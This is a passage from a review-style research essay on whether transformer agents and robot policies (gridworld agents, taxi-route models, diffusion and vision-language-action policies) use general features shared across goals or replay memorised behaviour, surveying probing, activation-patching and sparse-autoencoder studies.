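with the same weights for every grid. When the goal moves, h changes, but this raises or lowers the score of every cell by the same amount. The probe can't favour the left side of one grid and the right side of another, even if the activations contain a perfectly linear map. The two-layer probe can combine h with the coordinates and doesn't have this limitation. Training a separate linear probe for each position, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues did for maze walls, would be a fairer test.

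The decoded map helps explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one, so the agent may have acted sensibly on inaccurate information. However, at every grid size the agent's moves were optimal more often on the real grid than on the decoded map, so the model must have had some information that the probe missed.

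The accuracy of the map read by the probes fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, and both the agent and the goal became harder to locate. Accuracy in predicting the agent's next action rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Plans of five or more steps were easier to read before reasoning, though the accuracy for a whole five-step plan was only 7.3%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing its surroundings to representing its next move. The model may also have less need to carry the goal's location forward if the reasoning text states it, because it can refer back to the text. A monitor that reads the goal's location could therefore become less reliable during a single decision, even though the goal stays the same.

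Probes trained for a single grid size were more accurate overall than the general probes on the smaller grids, and about equally accurate on grids of 11×11 and above. One general probe can therefore serve all the sizes. However, the researchers did not test whether probes transfer between sizes, either by training a probe on 7×7 grids and testing it on 15×15 ones or by leaving one size out of training.

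They also did not apply the map probes to other goal structures, although they tested the agent's behaviour on some. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Probing the agent on its way to the key could show whether a probe for the goal's location keeps pointing at the final goal or switches to the key. If it switched, the network would be using one feature for the agent's next destination, whatever kind of object is there.

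Attempts to change the agent's goal through its activations mostly failed. The researchers took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, when done at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the answer. But copying every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model the other grid, so it does not isolate a goal feature. The goal's location can be read from this model's activations, but nobody has shown that this representation controls its moves.

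### Goal locations that researchers can move

Researchers have had more success moving a goal in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

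About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Eleven of them track the cheese. Mini and colleagues could often make the agent go to a particular part of the maze by setting the matching activation in one of these channels to a high value. They also replaced all 11 channels with values from other mazes and looked at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The most likely action there changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels represent the cheese's location partly independently of the walls. Moving the cheese itself still redirected the agent more reliably than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also track it.

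In a second experiment, the researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this vector often made the agent ignore the cheese. This also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two tiles of the original position, so the vector represents something like "cheese here" and does not control cheese-seeking in general. A similar vector for the top-right corner often worked in other mazes. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector could produce both effects at once, which suggests that the two goals have at least partly separate representations.

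The comparison with transformers has limits. A convolutional network uses the same filters at every position, so it is not surprising that one channel can represent the cheese anywhere in the maze. A transformer with a separate token for each cell would have to learn to reuse a feature across positions, and the maze transformers Stan and Terry had separate features for connections in different places.

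### What the goal changes, and what nobody has measured

Features that describe the agent's situation seem most likely to be shared across goals. Yun and colleagues could decode the agent's location under almost every instruction, and the smaller decision transformer detected walls in much the same way at different returns. The goal seems to affect how the network uses such features and which other details it preserves. In MemoryDT, the same instruction feature leads to opposite turns when the return changes, so two goals can share a feature that affects action differently under each.

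Goal features can also form without an explicit instruction. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* trained its transformer on runs in which an agent pursued a series of subgoals. The subgoals weren't labelled, so the probes that partly recovered them must have relied on what the network had inferred from the agent's behaviour. But recovering the current subgoal doesn't show that the network represents it the same way in every series.

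None of these gridworld transformer studies reports a probe trained under one set of instructions and tested under another. The most useful experiment would keep the scene fixed and change only the instruction. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) sets out such a test for OpenVLA, a robot policy that maps images and an instruction to actions. It runs the model on the same camera image with two instructions of equal length and copies activations from one run into the other. It does this separately for the words that differ between the instructions, for the remaining words, and for the position from which the network chooses its action. It then records which of ten goals the robot completes first, if any. Robot policies sometimes follow the scene and ignore the wording, but because the image here stays the same, a change of goal must come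 from the copied information about the instruction.

The same method would work in BabyAI. A researcher could run the agent in the same room under the instructions "go to the grey key" and "go to the red ball", then copy only the activations at the differing words from one run to the other. If the agent then went to the other object, and a location probe trained under the first instruction still worked under the second, the two goals would share the location feature and differ mainly in how the network selects a target. If redirecting the agent also required replacing the activations that represent its location or the room's layout, the network's representation of the scene would depend on the goal.

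## What is the evidence that agents look up memorised behaviour?

An agent could learn to achieve every goal in its training data by lookup alone, without any features that work for several goals. This is most plausible when the network is large and the training set is small, because the network can then store all the data. Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce recorded actions, which puts little pressure on it to do more than memorise them. Recalled actions also only have to be roughly right, because the agent observes its situation again after every action or short series of actions and can correct errors with the next one. We should therefore expect lookup to produce high success on training tasks.

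A lookup agent may still recognise its situation with features that all tasks share. The dispute is about how agents then choose an action.

### What lookup predicts about behaviour

The tests described earlier compare or change activations. The lookup view also has consequences for behaviour, which researchers can check without access to activations.

First, if an agent looks up memorised behaviour, its actions should jump as its situation changes gradually. Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations with a cup 10 cm and 20 cm to its right. If it computes its reach from the cup's position, moving the cup from 14 cm to 16 cm moves the hand by 2 cm. If it recalls the nearest demonstration, the hand goes to 10 cm when the cup is at 14 cm and to 20 cm when the cup is at 16 cm, missing it both times. This test suits robots because their movements vary continuously. It is less useful in a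 gridworld, where the correct action often changes abruptly from one cell to the next.

A lookup agent should also fail on new combinations of familiar parts. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* contains a task of this kind, in which a network receives a maze and a list of up to eight moves and must predict where the agent ends up. Four possible moves give 4⁸ = 65,536 lists of eight for every maze, but each maze family has only 4,000 training examples of that length. A network can't store an answer for each list, so to do well on new mazes it has to apply the rule for a single move repeatedly.

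Finally, a lookup agent should produce a normal-looking action even when its input is meaningless, because some stored case is always nearest to the input. If the agent instead computes its action from features such as the cup's position, a meaningless image should give those features odd values and lead to odd movements.

### A robot policy that replays its demonstrations

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that diffusion policies, a popular kind of robot policy, work by looking up memorised actions. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and, guided by camera images, removes noise from them step by step until they form a short sequence of actions. Such policies typically have over 100 million parameters but train on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. Practitioners usually keep training them long after the error on held-out data has started to rise,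 which is normally a sign of harmful memorisation. When He and colleagues stopped training when this error was lowest, the policy could not yet reproduce even its training actions.

Their main experiment used a single task, grasping a cup. They recorded one demonstration at each of 30 cup positions, spread evenly over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. The policy received images from a fixed camera and from another on the robot's wrist. To measure replay, the researchers compared each new action sequence r with the closest training sequence, 1, and the second closest, 2:

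S = 1 − d(r,1) / d(1,2),

where d is the average distance between two sequences. An exact replay has a score of 1, and a sequence halfway between the two training sequences has a score of 0.5.

At the 30 training positions the score was close to 1, but this would be true of any policy that had learned its demonstrations, so the other tests are more informative. With the cup between training positions, the policy's movement closely matched one of the four nearest demonstrations instead of blending them. The policy still followed a training sequence when the researchers added unfamiliar objects such as a hammer, changed the lighting, or even replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog. On such unfamiliar images, it seemed to default to one or two sequences.

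The cat and dog pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view, so the wrist camera could still show the real scene. This may be why the policy chose the correct training sequence in five of the seven tests with unfamiliar input, and it means the tests don't show what the policy would do with no meaningful input.

He and colleagues then built an explicit lookup table. An image network converts the two camera views, and optionally the position of the robot's hand, into a short vector. The system finds the training moment with the most similar vector and replays the actions recorded there. If no stored vector is similar enough, it flags the situation as unfamiliar. The researchers compared the table with the diffusion policy and with a simpler table that matches raw pixels.

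| Method | Success at training positions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | about 2.65 s |
| Lookup table with learned vectors | 100% | about 0.009 s |
| Lookup table with raw pixels | 63.3% | about 0.09 s |

The table with learned vectors took up 45.5 MB, compared with 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy, which makes it a practical substitute in a small task. But equal success at the training positions is weak evidence that the two work the same way, since a policy that computed its reach rather than looking it up would succeed there too. Lookup also depends on good features. The pixel table found the right demonstration every time at the start but often failed to complete the grasp, perhaps because raw pixels are a poor guide to which moment of a demonstration matches the present one.

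### Does the result apply to transformers?

The diffusion policy in these tests was an image encoder combined with a U-Net (a network that compresses its input in stages and then expands it again), not a transformer. In a workshop version of the paper, He and colleagues report the same trend in simple multi-layer perceptrons.

The 2026 version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, also used the same data to train ACT, a transformer that predicts short sequences of actions, and GR00T, a vision-language-action policy pretrained on a large amount of other data. ACT blended demonstrations instead of replaying them, but did poorly on unfamiliar input. GR00T also blended them and handled unfamiliar input well, although He and colleagues describe its behaviour there as a mixture of blending and memorisation in their conference slides. Small datasets therefore don't always produce lookup, and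 ACT, the only transformer trained from scratch, showed the least of it.

The scores support this ranking but are less clear-cut than the word "memorise" suggests. According to a third-party summary of *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the scores with visual distractors were 0.84 for the diffusion policy, 0.80 for GR00T and 0.28 for ACT. As the cup moved through the empty square, they were 0.69, 0.73 and 0.41. If a policy blended two neighbouring demonstrations perfectly, its score would fall from 1 to 0.5 and rise again as the cup moved in a straight line from one position to the other. That averages 0.75, so the diffusion policy's 0.69 is compatible with blending. ACT's low scores are also ambiguous, because a policy that moves inaccurately also gets a low score.

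Diffusion models also memorise less when their training data cover the possibilities more densely. He and colleagues trained small diffusion models to generate points on simple shapes such as a star. A relatively large model trained on few examples mostly reproduced them, while the same model trained on 100,000 examples learned the whole shape. Even with few examples, it sometimes generated new points between examples that lay close together. He and colleagues acknowledge that the robot results may therefore not extend to policies trained on much more data.

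He and colleagues report that the diffusion policy also stayed close to its training sequences in simulated tasks, but they compared it with ACT and GR00T only on the cup task. A more basic limitation is that none of their tests shows whether one policy uses the same features for several tasks. ACT could blend demonstrations of grasping a cup and still use entirely separate features for opening a drawer. The scores also measure only outputs, so the diffusion policy might represent the cup's position accurately but lose this information when it selects an action sequence. Training a probe at the demonstrated positions and testing it at positions between them would help to check this. A later section covers studies that looked for memorised features inside robot policies.

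### Goals the agent passed but never pursued

Rats that explore a maze when they are neither hungry nor thirsty ignore the food and water there. If they return hungry, they run straight to the food, so they must have learned its location when it was of no use to them. Psychologists call this latent learning. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) built a gridworld to test whether artificial agents do the same.

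The agent navigates fixed mazes that recur throughout training. Each contains 20 objects, and the agent sees only the 5×5 block of squares around it. To head straight for an object outside this view, it must have stored something about the maze in its weights. In BabyAI and the text mazes, by contrast, the input contains the layout. This difference changes what lookup would mean, because some memorisation is unavoidable here. The agent could memorise one map that serves every goal, or a separate route to each goal.

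In each maze, 15 objects served as goals during training and the other five never did, though the agent often passed them. The five differed between mazes, so an object held out in one could be a goal in another. The test therefore combines a familiar maze with a familiar kind of goal. If the agent used a single map and a general method for finding routes, it should do about as well on the five held-out objects as on the rest.

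Lampinen and colleagues trained networks in two ways. In the imitation version, the network learned to predict optimal routes through 100 mazes of 5×5 rooms, written as text. Its input began with the goal and the maze number. In the reinforcement learning version, the agent received pixels and trained in 3,072 mazes of 7×7 rooms, some of which occurred far more often than others. It pursued five goals in a row in the same maze, so it could benefit from remembering what it had just seen.

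Both agents reached held-out goals much less often than trained ones. They still reached some held-out goals, since an agent can sometimes find an object by wandering around. The paper plots the success rates but doesn't state their values.

Training gave both agents some reason to represent objects that were not the current goal. The reinforcement learning agent also had to reconstruct what it observed, and the imitation agent had to predict its next observation as well as its next action. The agents therefore can't have failed merely because training let them ignore those objects. What they learned about the objects apparently didn't help them find a route there.

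A simpler experiment in the same paper isolates this failure. The researchers trained a transformer on 4,096 codebooks, each of which maps 40 input symbols to output symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the written definition but never in an encoding exercise. The network could encode with these pairs when the definition was in its input. Without the definition, its encoding accuracy on them was close to zero, even though it could recite the definition from memory.

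### What retrieving past episodes adds

Lampinen and colleagues also tested oracle retrieval, in which a program chose relevant past episodes and gave the agents access to them. Success on held-out goals rose significantly in both versions of the gridworld but stayed far below success on trained goals. In the codebook experiment, retrieval largely solved the problem.

Retrieval worked well only if training had taught the network to use its context. A reinforcement learning agent trained with retrieval but only one goal per episode did well on objects it had trained on and failed on held-out ones. The number of mazes also mattered, as discussed in a later section. In a related text experiment, irrelevant episodes did not help, so the improvement there came from the content of the retrieved text.

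These results suggest that the agents can use information about a maze flexibly when it is in the input, but that the knowledge in their weights is tied to the goals they trained on. This is good evidence against a single stored map that works equally well for every object. It is weaker evidence that the agents store separate routes, for two reasons.

First, the test on trained goals used starting points where no training episode had begun. The agent may still have crossed those squares in episodes that began elsewhere, so a table that stores one move for each square and goal could pass the test. An agent that computes routes would also pass, so success on trained goals doesn't show whether the agent looks up moves or computes routes.

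Second, the benefit of retrieval in the imitation version may come from a kind of lookup. The program chose episodes from the same maze that began at or near the agent's starting point and included the goal object. The agent could copy the old route until it saw the object and then walk to it, without combining its experiences into a map.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only behaviour, but probes could help settle what the weights contain. If a probe trained to read the direction of goal objects also worked for the held-out objects, the agent would have the right information but fail to use it. If the probe failed, the agent's features might be specific to trained goals. A transformer trained on taxi routes shows why it matters to distinguish what a model does from what its weights contain.

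### A faithful map behind incoherent routes

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. The best model was trained on random walks, which wander instead of taking the shortest route. It chose a legal turn 99% of the time, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its outputs was full of streets that don't exist. The model also performed much worse when they forced the taxi off course. They concluded that it was very far from recovering the real map.

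Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of this random-walk model and reached the opposite conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

To check that the model uses these directions, they chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the destination but on different sides of it. With the taxi at X, they subtracted X's direction from the activations and added T's. In 93% of 200 such cases, the model then chose the move that leads from T to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections. Edits using directions learned by probes worked at most 59% of the time, although those directions were almost as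 accurate for reading the position as the averaged ones (98.1% compared with 99.7%).

The model also represents the streets between intersections. When the researchers added one intersection's direction and then gave the model a move, the correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of streets. A separate feature, which they call a goal compass, represents which way the destination lies from the taxi. Fixing it to north or south made the taxi travel that way. Removing it left the moves legal but made the taxi much less likely to reach distant destinations.

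This model has memorised Manhattan's street map, which is stored in its weights and doesn't appear in the input. Part of its method resembles a table, because each intersection's direction raises the scores of the moves that are legal there. But the model combines this table with a compass that works for destinations all over the city, so it doesn't need to memorise behaviour in the form of a route for each pair of origin and destination.

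### Why the reconstructed map was wrong

The 4,516 intersections share a small part of the model's activation space, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the direction of another intersection can become the most active, and the model may then choose a move that is legal only there. The overlap limits these errors somewhat, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions.

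The test rides made such errors more likely because their origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training, and the signal was weakest late in a ride that was still far from its destination. Even so, only 8.5% of rides contained an illegal move. Over 1,000 rides, that would put at least 85 false streets on the reconstructed map, enough to make a mostly accurate model look incoherent. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides with an illegal move fell to 2.7%. The same edit raised success on forced detours only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so weak position signals don't explain every failure.

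Another of the original tests checked whether the model accepts the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection. This is close to a behavioural test of whether a feature is shared across histories. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, including the failures, the activations after both routes identified the correct intersection. The model went wrong later, during the difficult continuations.

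### Models trained on other routes

This does not hold for the other training sets. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to models trained on shortest paths and on shortest paths with added noise.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where changing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
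| Correct next intersection read by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Average error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Test rides without an illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Success on forced detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The models trained on shortest paths have a working compass but only a weak map. Model size can't explain the weak map, because the models trained on noisy paths and random walks have the same architecture. The original conclusion that the map is incoherent may be roughly right for the shortest-path models. They might follow the compass and rely on memorised fragments of common routes, although nobody has shown this directly. Most of their test rides contain no illegal moves, so they must have some information about the streets that these measurements miss.

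In the taxi study, both kinds of model produced illegal moves, but only the random-walk model had a faithful map. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone which failing agents have good features. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* takes anything short of perfect accuracy as a sign that a network has not fully learned the rules and may be relying on memorised transitions. The taxi study weakens that inference, because the random-walk model was imperfect for another reason.

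### When the same maze is written differently

Changing a maze's notation also tests for lookup, because the correct route stays the same. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four language models mazes in two formats, a list of connected cells and a grid of characters. On mazes from 5×5 to 7×7, Gemini-2.5-Flash found the correct path 80–86% of the time with lists but only 16–34% with grids, even when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' spatial reasoning depends on the format and that the models don't build robust models of space.

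The result shows that success in one notation is poor evidence of success in another. It is weaker evidence about internal features, because the formats also differ in difficulty. A list states every connection, but a model reading a grid first has to work out which characters on different lines are neighbours. It could fail at this step even if it uses the same features in both formats to find a path once it has the connections. It's also unclear how closely the formats match. The sample grid printed in the paper has no solution, because walls block every side from which a path could enter the target, though the grid may be only an illustration.

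In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed almost completely on 5×5 mazes in list format when asked for the path directly, but solved 78% of them when the prompt told it to reason first. Its weights were the same in both cases, so its failure on the direct prompt didn't show the limit of what it could do. Testing whether features are shared across notations would require recording activations, for example by training a probe to detect connections between cells in lists and testing it on grids of the same mazes.

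## How many features of multi-task robot policies are general?

He et al. inferred from a diffusion policy's movements that it replays its demonstrations. Researchers have examined features directly in vision-language-action (VLA) policies. A VLA policy is usually a vision-language model, a transformer pretrained on images and text, that has been trained further to control a robot. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the white mug on the plate", and outputs arm movements. One set of weights handles dozens or even thousands of instructions, so these policies are multi-task transformer agents, though far larger than the gridworld ones.

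Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, sorted the SAE features of two VLA policies into general and memorised ones. They labelled between 89% and more than 99% of the features as memorised, depending on the policy and its training data. This does not establish that VLA policies mostly store separate behaviour for each task, because the labels depend on when a feature is active, not on what it does, and a few features can have most of the effect on behaviour.

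### Sorting features by when they are active

The main policy in the study, π0.5, has two parts. PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 18 transformer layers, processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network called the action expert, also with 18 layers, attends to PaliGemma's results and produces the next 50 actions by removing noise in ten steps. The other policy, OpenVLA, is a single 32-layer language model that outputs actions as tokens.

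Swann and colleagues recorded activations from two versions of π0.5 and from OpenVLA. For the π0.5 version fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, they used 1,693 demonstrations of 40 tasks. For the version fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of about 75,000 real-world robot episodes, they used a sample of 2,000 episodes with 1,545 different instructions. For OpenVLA, they used 428 LIBERO episodes covering 10 tasks.

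At each timestep, they averaged the activations of all the tokens in a layer into one vector, then trained an SAE on these vectors. Each PaliGemma dictionary had 2,048 features, of which about 100 could be active at once. To sort the features, the researchers calculated four statistics for each:

- coverage (c), the share of episodes in which the feature is active at some point;
- onset count (o), the average number of times it switches on in those episodes;
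- run length (r), the share of an episode for which it stays on after switching on;
- magnitude (a), the typical strength of its activation.

A general feature such as "grasping" should switch on briefly in many episodes. A memorised feature should stay on through most of a few similar episodes. The researchers compared activations with video and labelled 15 clear examples of each kind by hand. They then fitted a logistic regression to these 30 examples:

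P(general) = σ(β₀ + β₁o + β₂c + β₃a + β₄r),

where σ converts the sum into a probability. They fitted the weights β separately for LIBERO and DROID and applied the result to every feature.

| Policy and dataset | Layers | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 5 | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 4 (PaliGemma) | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 4 (PaliGemma) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

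### Grasping, carrying and placing

The general features that Swann and colleagues describe in detail mostly correspond to stages of handling an object. In the LIBERO version of π0.5, one feature switches on when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another is active while the robot carries an object and grows stronger as the object nears its destination. A third is active when the gripper is above the target, just before a grasp. All three are active in more than 99% of episodes, whatever the scene or object.

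The DROID version has similar features. One activates during pinch grasps of thin objects, such as plate edges, towels and utensil handles, and about half as strongly during wider grasps of cans and blocks. Another activates at the transitions between stages of a task, and did so 16 times in an episode where the robot moved eight bottles.

To test whether such features affect behaviour, the researchers added the features' directions to PaliGemma's activations while the robot worked in simulation. They steered with the pre-grasp feature in three tasks, involving a bowl, a moka pot and a can of soup. Each time, the arm moved to the target and hovered above it without grasping it. Steering with the carrying feature, also in three tasks, made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. In one run, the arm hit a basket and pushed it aside.

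These two features therefore have the same causal role in several tasks, which is the third of the four strengths of sharing. Success counts over many runs and a comparison with random directions would make the evidence stronger. Swann and colleagues also report that steering with many features that had a clear meaning produced weak or unpredictable effects. Memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to make it repeat a memorised movement. The March 2026 version of the paper tests steering only in simulation, but a later study credits the work with steering a real robot's choice of object.

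### How the sorting rule affects the count

The LIBERO weights make it hard for a feature that switches on only once per episode to count as general. Swann and colleagues give the example of a feature for the robot's starting pose. It is active in 73% of episodes, always within the first 20 timesteps and regardless of the task. Its onset count is 1, so the regression gives

−4.20 + 1.89 × 1 + 1.80 × 0.732 + 0.52 × 0.037 − 0.36 × 0.127 ≈ −1.02,

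which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. The rule therefore labels it memorised. Even if the feature were active in every episode, the probability would be only 0.37. A connection feature in the maze transformer Terry would probably fail the same rule, because it is active once in each maze that contains the connection.

With the DROID weights, the same four statistics give

−1.78 + 0.74 × 1 + 2.36 × 0.732 + 0.35 × 0.037 − 1.04 × 0.127 ≈ 0.57,

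or a probability of 0.64, so the feature would count as general. There is a reason for this difference. DROID has far more varied scenes and instructions, so high coverage is better evidence of generality there. But it means that the two shares are not on a common scale, and part of the drop from 97.4% to 89.2% may come from the rule and not from the policy.

The DROID rule also misses some general features. One feature is active in 86% of the episodes whose instructions mention a lid, across metal, glass, paper and plastic lids in different scenes. The rule labels it memorised because lids are rare in the dataset and the feature stays on for almost the entire episode. The long activation suggests it represents something like "this task involves a lid" rather than the grasp, but either would be useful in many tasks. Swann and colleagues conclude that their method probably undercounts general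 features.

The rule classified all 30 labelled LIBERO examples correctly in cross-validation, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy. A rule that is wrong 5% of the time would still classify all 30 correctly about one time in five, and it would mislabel about 360 of the 7,175 LIBERO features, nearly twice the number labelled general. The researchers also excluded ambiguous features from the labelled examples, so the true error rate is probably higher than the cross-validation suggests.

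Averaging over tokens may have affected the results too. PaliGemma receives 768 image tokens but only about 21 text tokens, so the instruction contributes less than 3% of the average. Much of the image stays the same throughout an episode, which favours features that respond to a scene and stay active.

### Datasets and training methods

Swann and colleagues argue that larger and more diverse datasets produce more general features, because the share of general features rises from the ten LIBERO tasks to the full LIBERO set and then to DROID. This is plausible, but the first step also changes the policy from OpenVLA to π0.5, and the second also changes the sorting rule and moves from simulation to the real world. It is also unclear whether the OpenVLA recordings came from the tasks it was fine-tuned on. Swann and colleagues name a version fine-tuned on LIBERO's spatial tasks, but say the recordings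 came from the goal tasks and that these matched the fine-tuning data.

A comparison within DROID avoids some of these problems. During ordinary fine-tuning of π0.5, feature coverage fell and run length rose, which suggests that features were becoming more specific. Both trends reversed under knowledge insulation, a training method meant to preserve a pretrained model's general abilities while it learns to control a robot. With ordinary fine-tuning, the median P(general) was 0.190 after 10,000 steps and about 0.18 from 30,000 to 90,000 steps, compared with 0.206 under knowledge insulation. Swann and colleagues describe these shifts as subtle and call for a more rigorous evaluation.

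### A second count gives different shares

Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, sorted features into three groups and found much lower shares of memorised features for π0.5. They split general features into reactive ones, which respond to the current situation, and predictive ones, which carry information about later states or actions. A grasping feature would be reactive if it is active during the grasp and predictive if it becomes active beforehand.

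They used the four statistics from Swann and colleagues and added three. One measures how closely a feature's direction matches the network's later activations, another how likely the feature is to stay active, and the third how well it predicts the next actions. They trained separate SAEs on activations connected with the current images and with the actions. These are their results for the three VLA policies on LIBERO:

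| Policy | Memorised, current images | Memorised, actions | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 67.4% | 52.3% | 66.9% |
| π0.5 | 64.1% | 44.4% | 96.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.4% | 36.5% | 95.8% |

Almost all the other features were reactive. Predictive features made up at most 1.2% in any of these policies.

For π0.5 on LIBERO, the memorised share is therefore 97.4% in one study and 64.1% or 44.4% in the other. The studies used different layers, statistics and hand-labelled examples. Swann and colleagues also recorded activations on training demonstrations, while Mai and colleagues recorded them as the policies performed the tasks. Mai and colleagues describe their labels as weak annotations, not ground truth. Each policy's hand-checked sample contains exactly 15 memorised features, so the samples can't be used to check the overall shares.

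The result for π0.5 also depends on how we combine the two dictionaries. The image dictionary has 5,108 active features and the action dictionary only 242, so pooling them gives a memorised share of 63%, almost the same as for the images alone. Averaging the two dictionaries' percentages instead gives 54%. Neither figure is obviously right for the whole policy.

The table also shows that a high memorised share doesn't prevent success on familiar tasks. X-VLA succeeded almost as often as π0.5, although 99.4% of its image features were labelled memorised. The shares varied even more among policies that also learn to predict future observations, from about 2% in some parts of these networks to 85% in others.

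### Why a share of features is not a share of influence

An SAE's dictionary can contain many narrow features even if the policy mostly relies on a few general ones. Suppose a policy has 10 general features, and the SAE also learns one feature for each of LIBERO's roughly 20 scenes. A third of the learned features are general. If the SAE instead learns one feature for each of the 1,693 demonstrations, the general share falls to 0.6%, although the policy has not changed. The dictionaries in the first study were large enough for this, with 2,048 entries. Dictionary size can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, though, because Mai and colleagues used a larger image dictionary for π0.5 and found a smaller memorised share.

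General features can also make up a different share of the active features than of the whole dictionary. In PaliGemma's layer 5, Swann and colleagues labelled 32 of 2,044 LIBERO features (1.6%) as general. If 100 features are active at a given moment, between 0 and 32 of them could be general. In the DROID version, the same layer has 104 general features, so all 100 active features could be general. The memorised share of the dictionary is therefore a poor guide to how much of the policy's activity is general at any one time, especially for DROID.

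A feature can also be active without affecting what the robot does. The published totals include features from four PaliGemma layers, the last of which is layer 17. When Swann and colleagues steered with random features from that layer, the arm's movement did not change at all. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that π0.5 discards this layer's final output before the action expert can use it. Features from layer 17 therefore count towards the totals but cannot affect the robot.

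### Finding features through events

Jin and colleagues chose features without sorting them by how often or how long they are active. They first looked for key moments in the path of the robot's hand, using an algorithm that picked the fewest points that could be joined by straight lines and stay close to the path. This usually gave four to seven points per run. They then grouped similar moments from different runs of the same task, using the camera images, the state of the robot and how far the run had progressed. They treated groups that occurred in at least half of a task's runs as events, such as a grasp or a release.

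Next, they scored each SAE feature by how sharply its activation changed around these events. A feature could score highly by switching on briefly, or by switching on or off and staying that way, so a single onset in an episode was no disadvantage. They used the score to choose features for tests of causal effect, not to classify them as general or memorised.

In those tests, the researchers set one feature at a time to zero and measured task success on LIBERO. They compared the highest-scoring features with two other groups: features with high average activation and randomly chosen features.

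| Part of the policy | Normal success | Event-based features | High average activation | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| PaliGemma, layer 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

The 48.8% figure for OpenVLA is an average over five features tested separately. The top three caused nearly all the damage, which implies a drop of about 30 percentage points for each. About 2,600 features in that layer were ever active, so a feature can be a tiny part of the dictionary and still have a large effect on behaviour.

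The effect is even more extreme in the action expert, where removing any one of the top three of about 400 active features in layer 0 brought success to zero. But this doesn't necessarily mean that those features represent something the task requires. Setting a strong, constantly active feature to zero may push the network far outside its normal range, and Jin and colleagues saw the arm become unstable in such tests. The OpenVLA result is easier to interpret because removing features with high average activation had little effect there. Strong activation alone therefore probably doesn't explain the damage from removing event-based features.

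Removing single features from PaliGemma had almost no effect, but removing 16 random active features from layer 0 at once cut success on LIBERO's goal tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%. Other features may compensate for the loss of one feature but not of 16. The small effects of single removals therefore do not show that the layers are unimportant, and adding up those effects would greatly underestimate the features' combined influence.

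Jin and colleagues also tested whether features selected on one task matter in another. In both OpenVLA and the action expert of π0.5, removing these features reduced success by nearly the same amount on the original task and on a different task from the same group. This is evidence that the tasks share features in OpenVLA, but it is weaker evidence for the action expert, where removing a feature often destroys all behaviour.

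None of this shows that general features as a group matter more than memorised ones. A fair test would remove general and memorised features separately, changing the activations by the same total each time, and compare how much performance drops on familiar and new tasks. If memorised features matter mainly in the demonstrations they came from, removing them should hurt familiar tasks much more than new ones.

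### Injecting one task's activations into another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced large parts of a policy's computation instead of editing single features. The current version of the study covers five VLA policies and ACT, which receives no instruction, with more than 420,000 simulated and physical runs.

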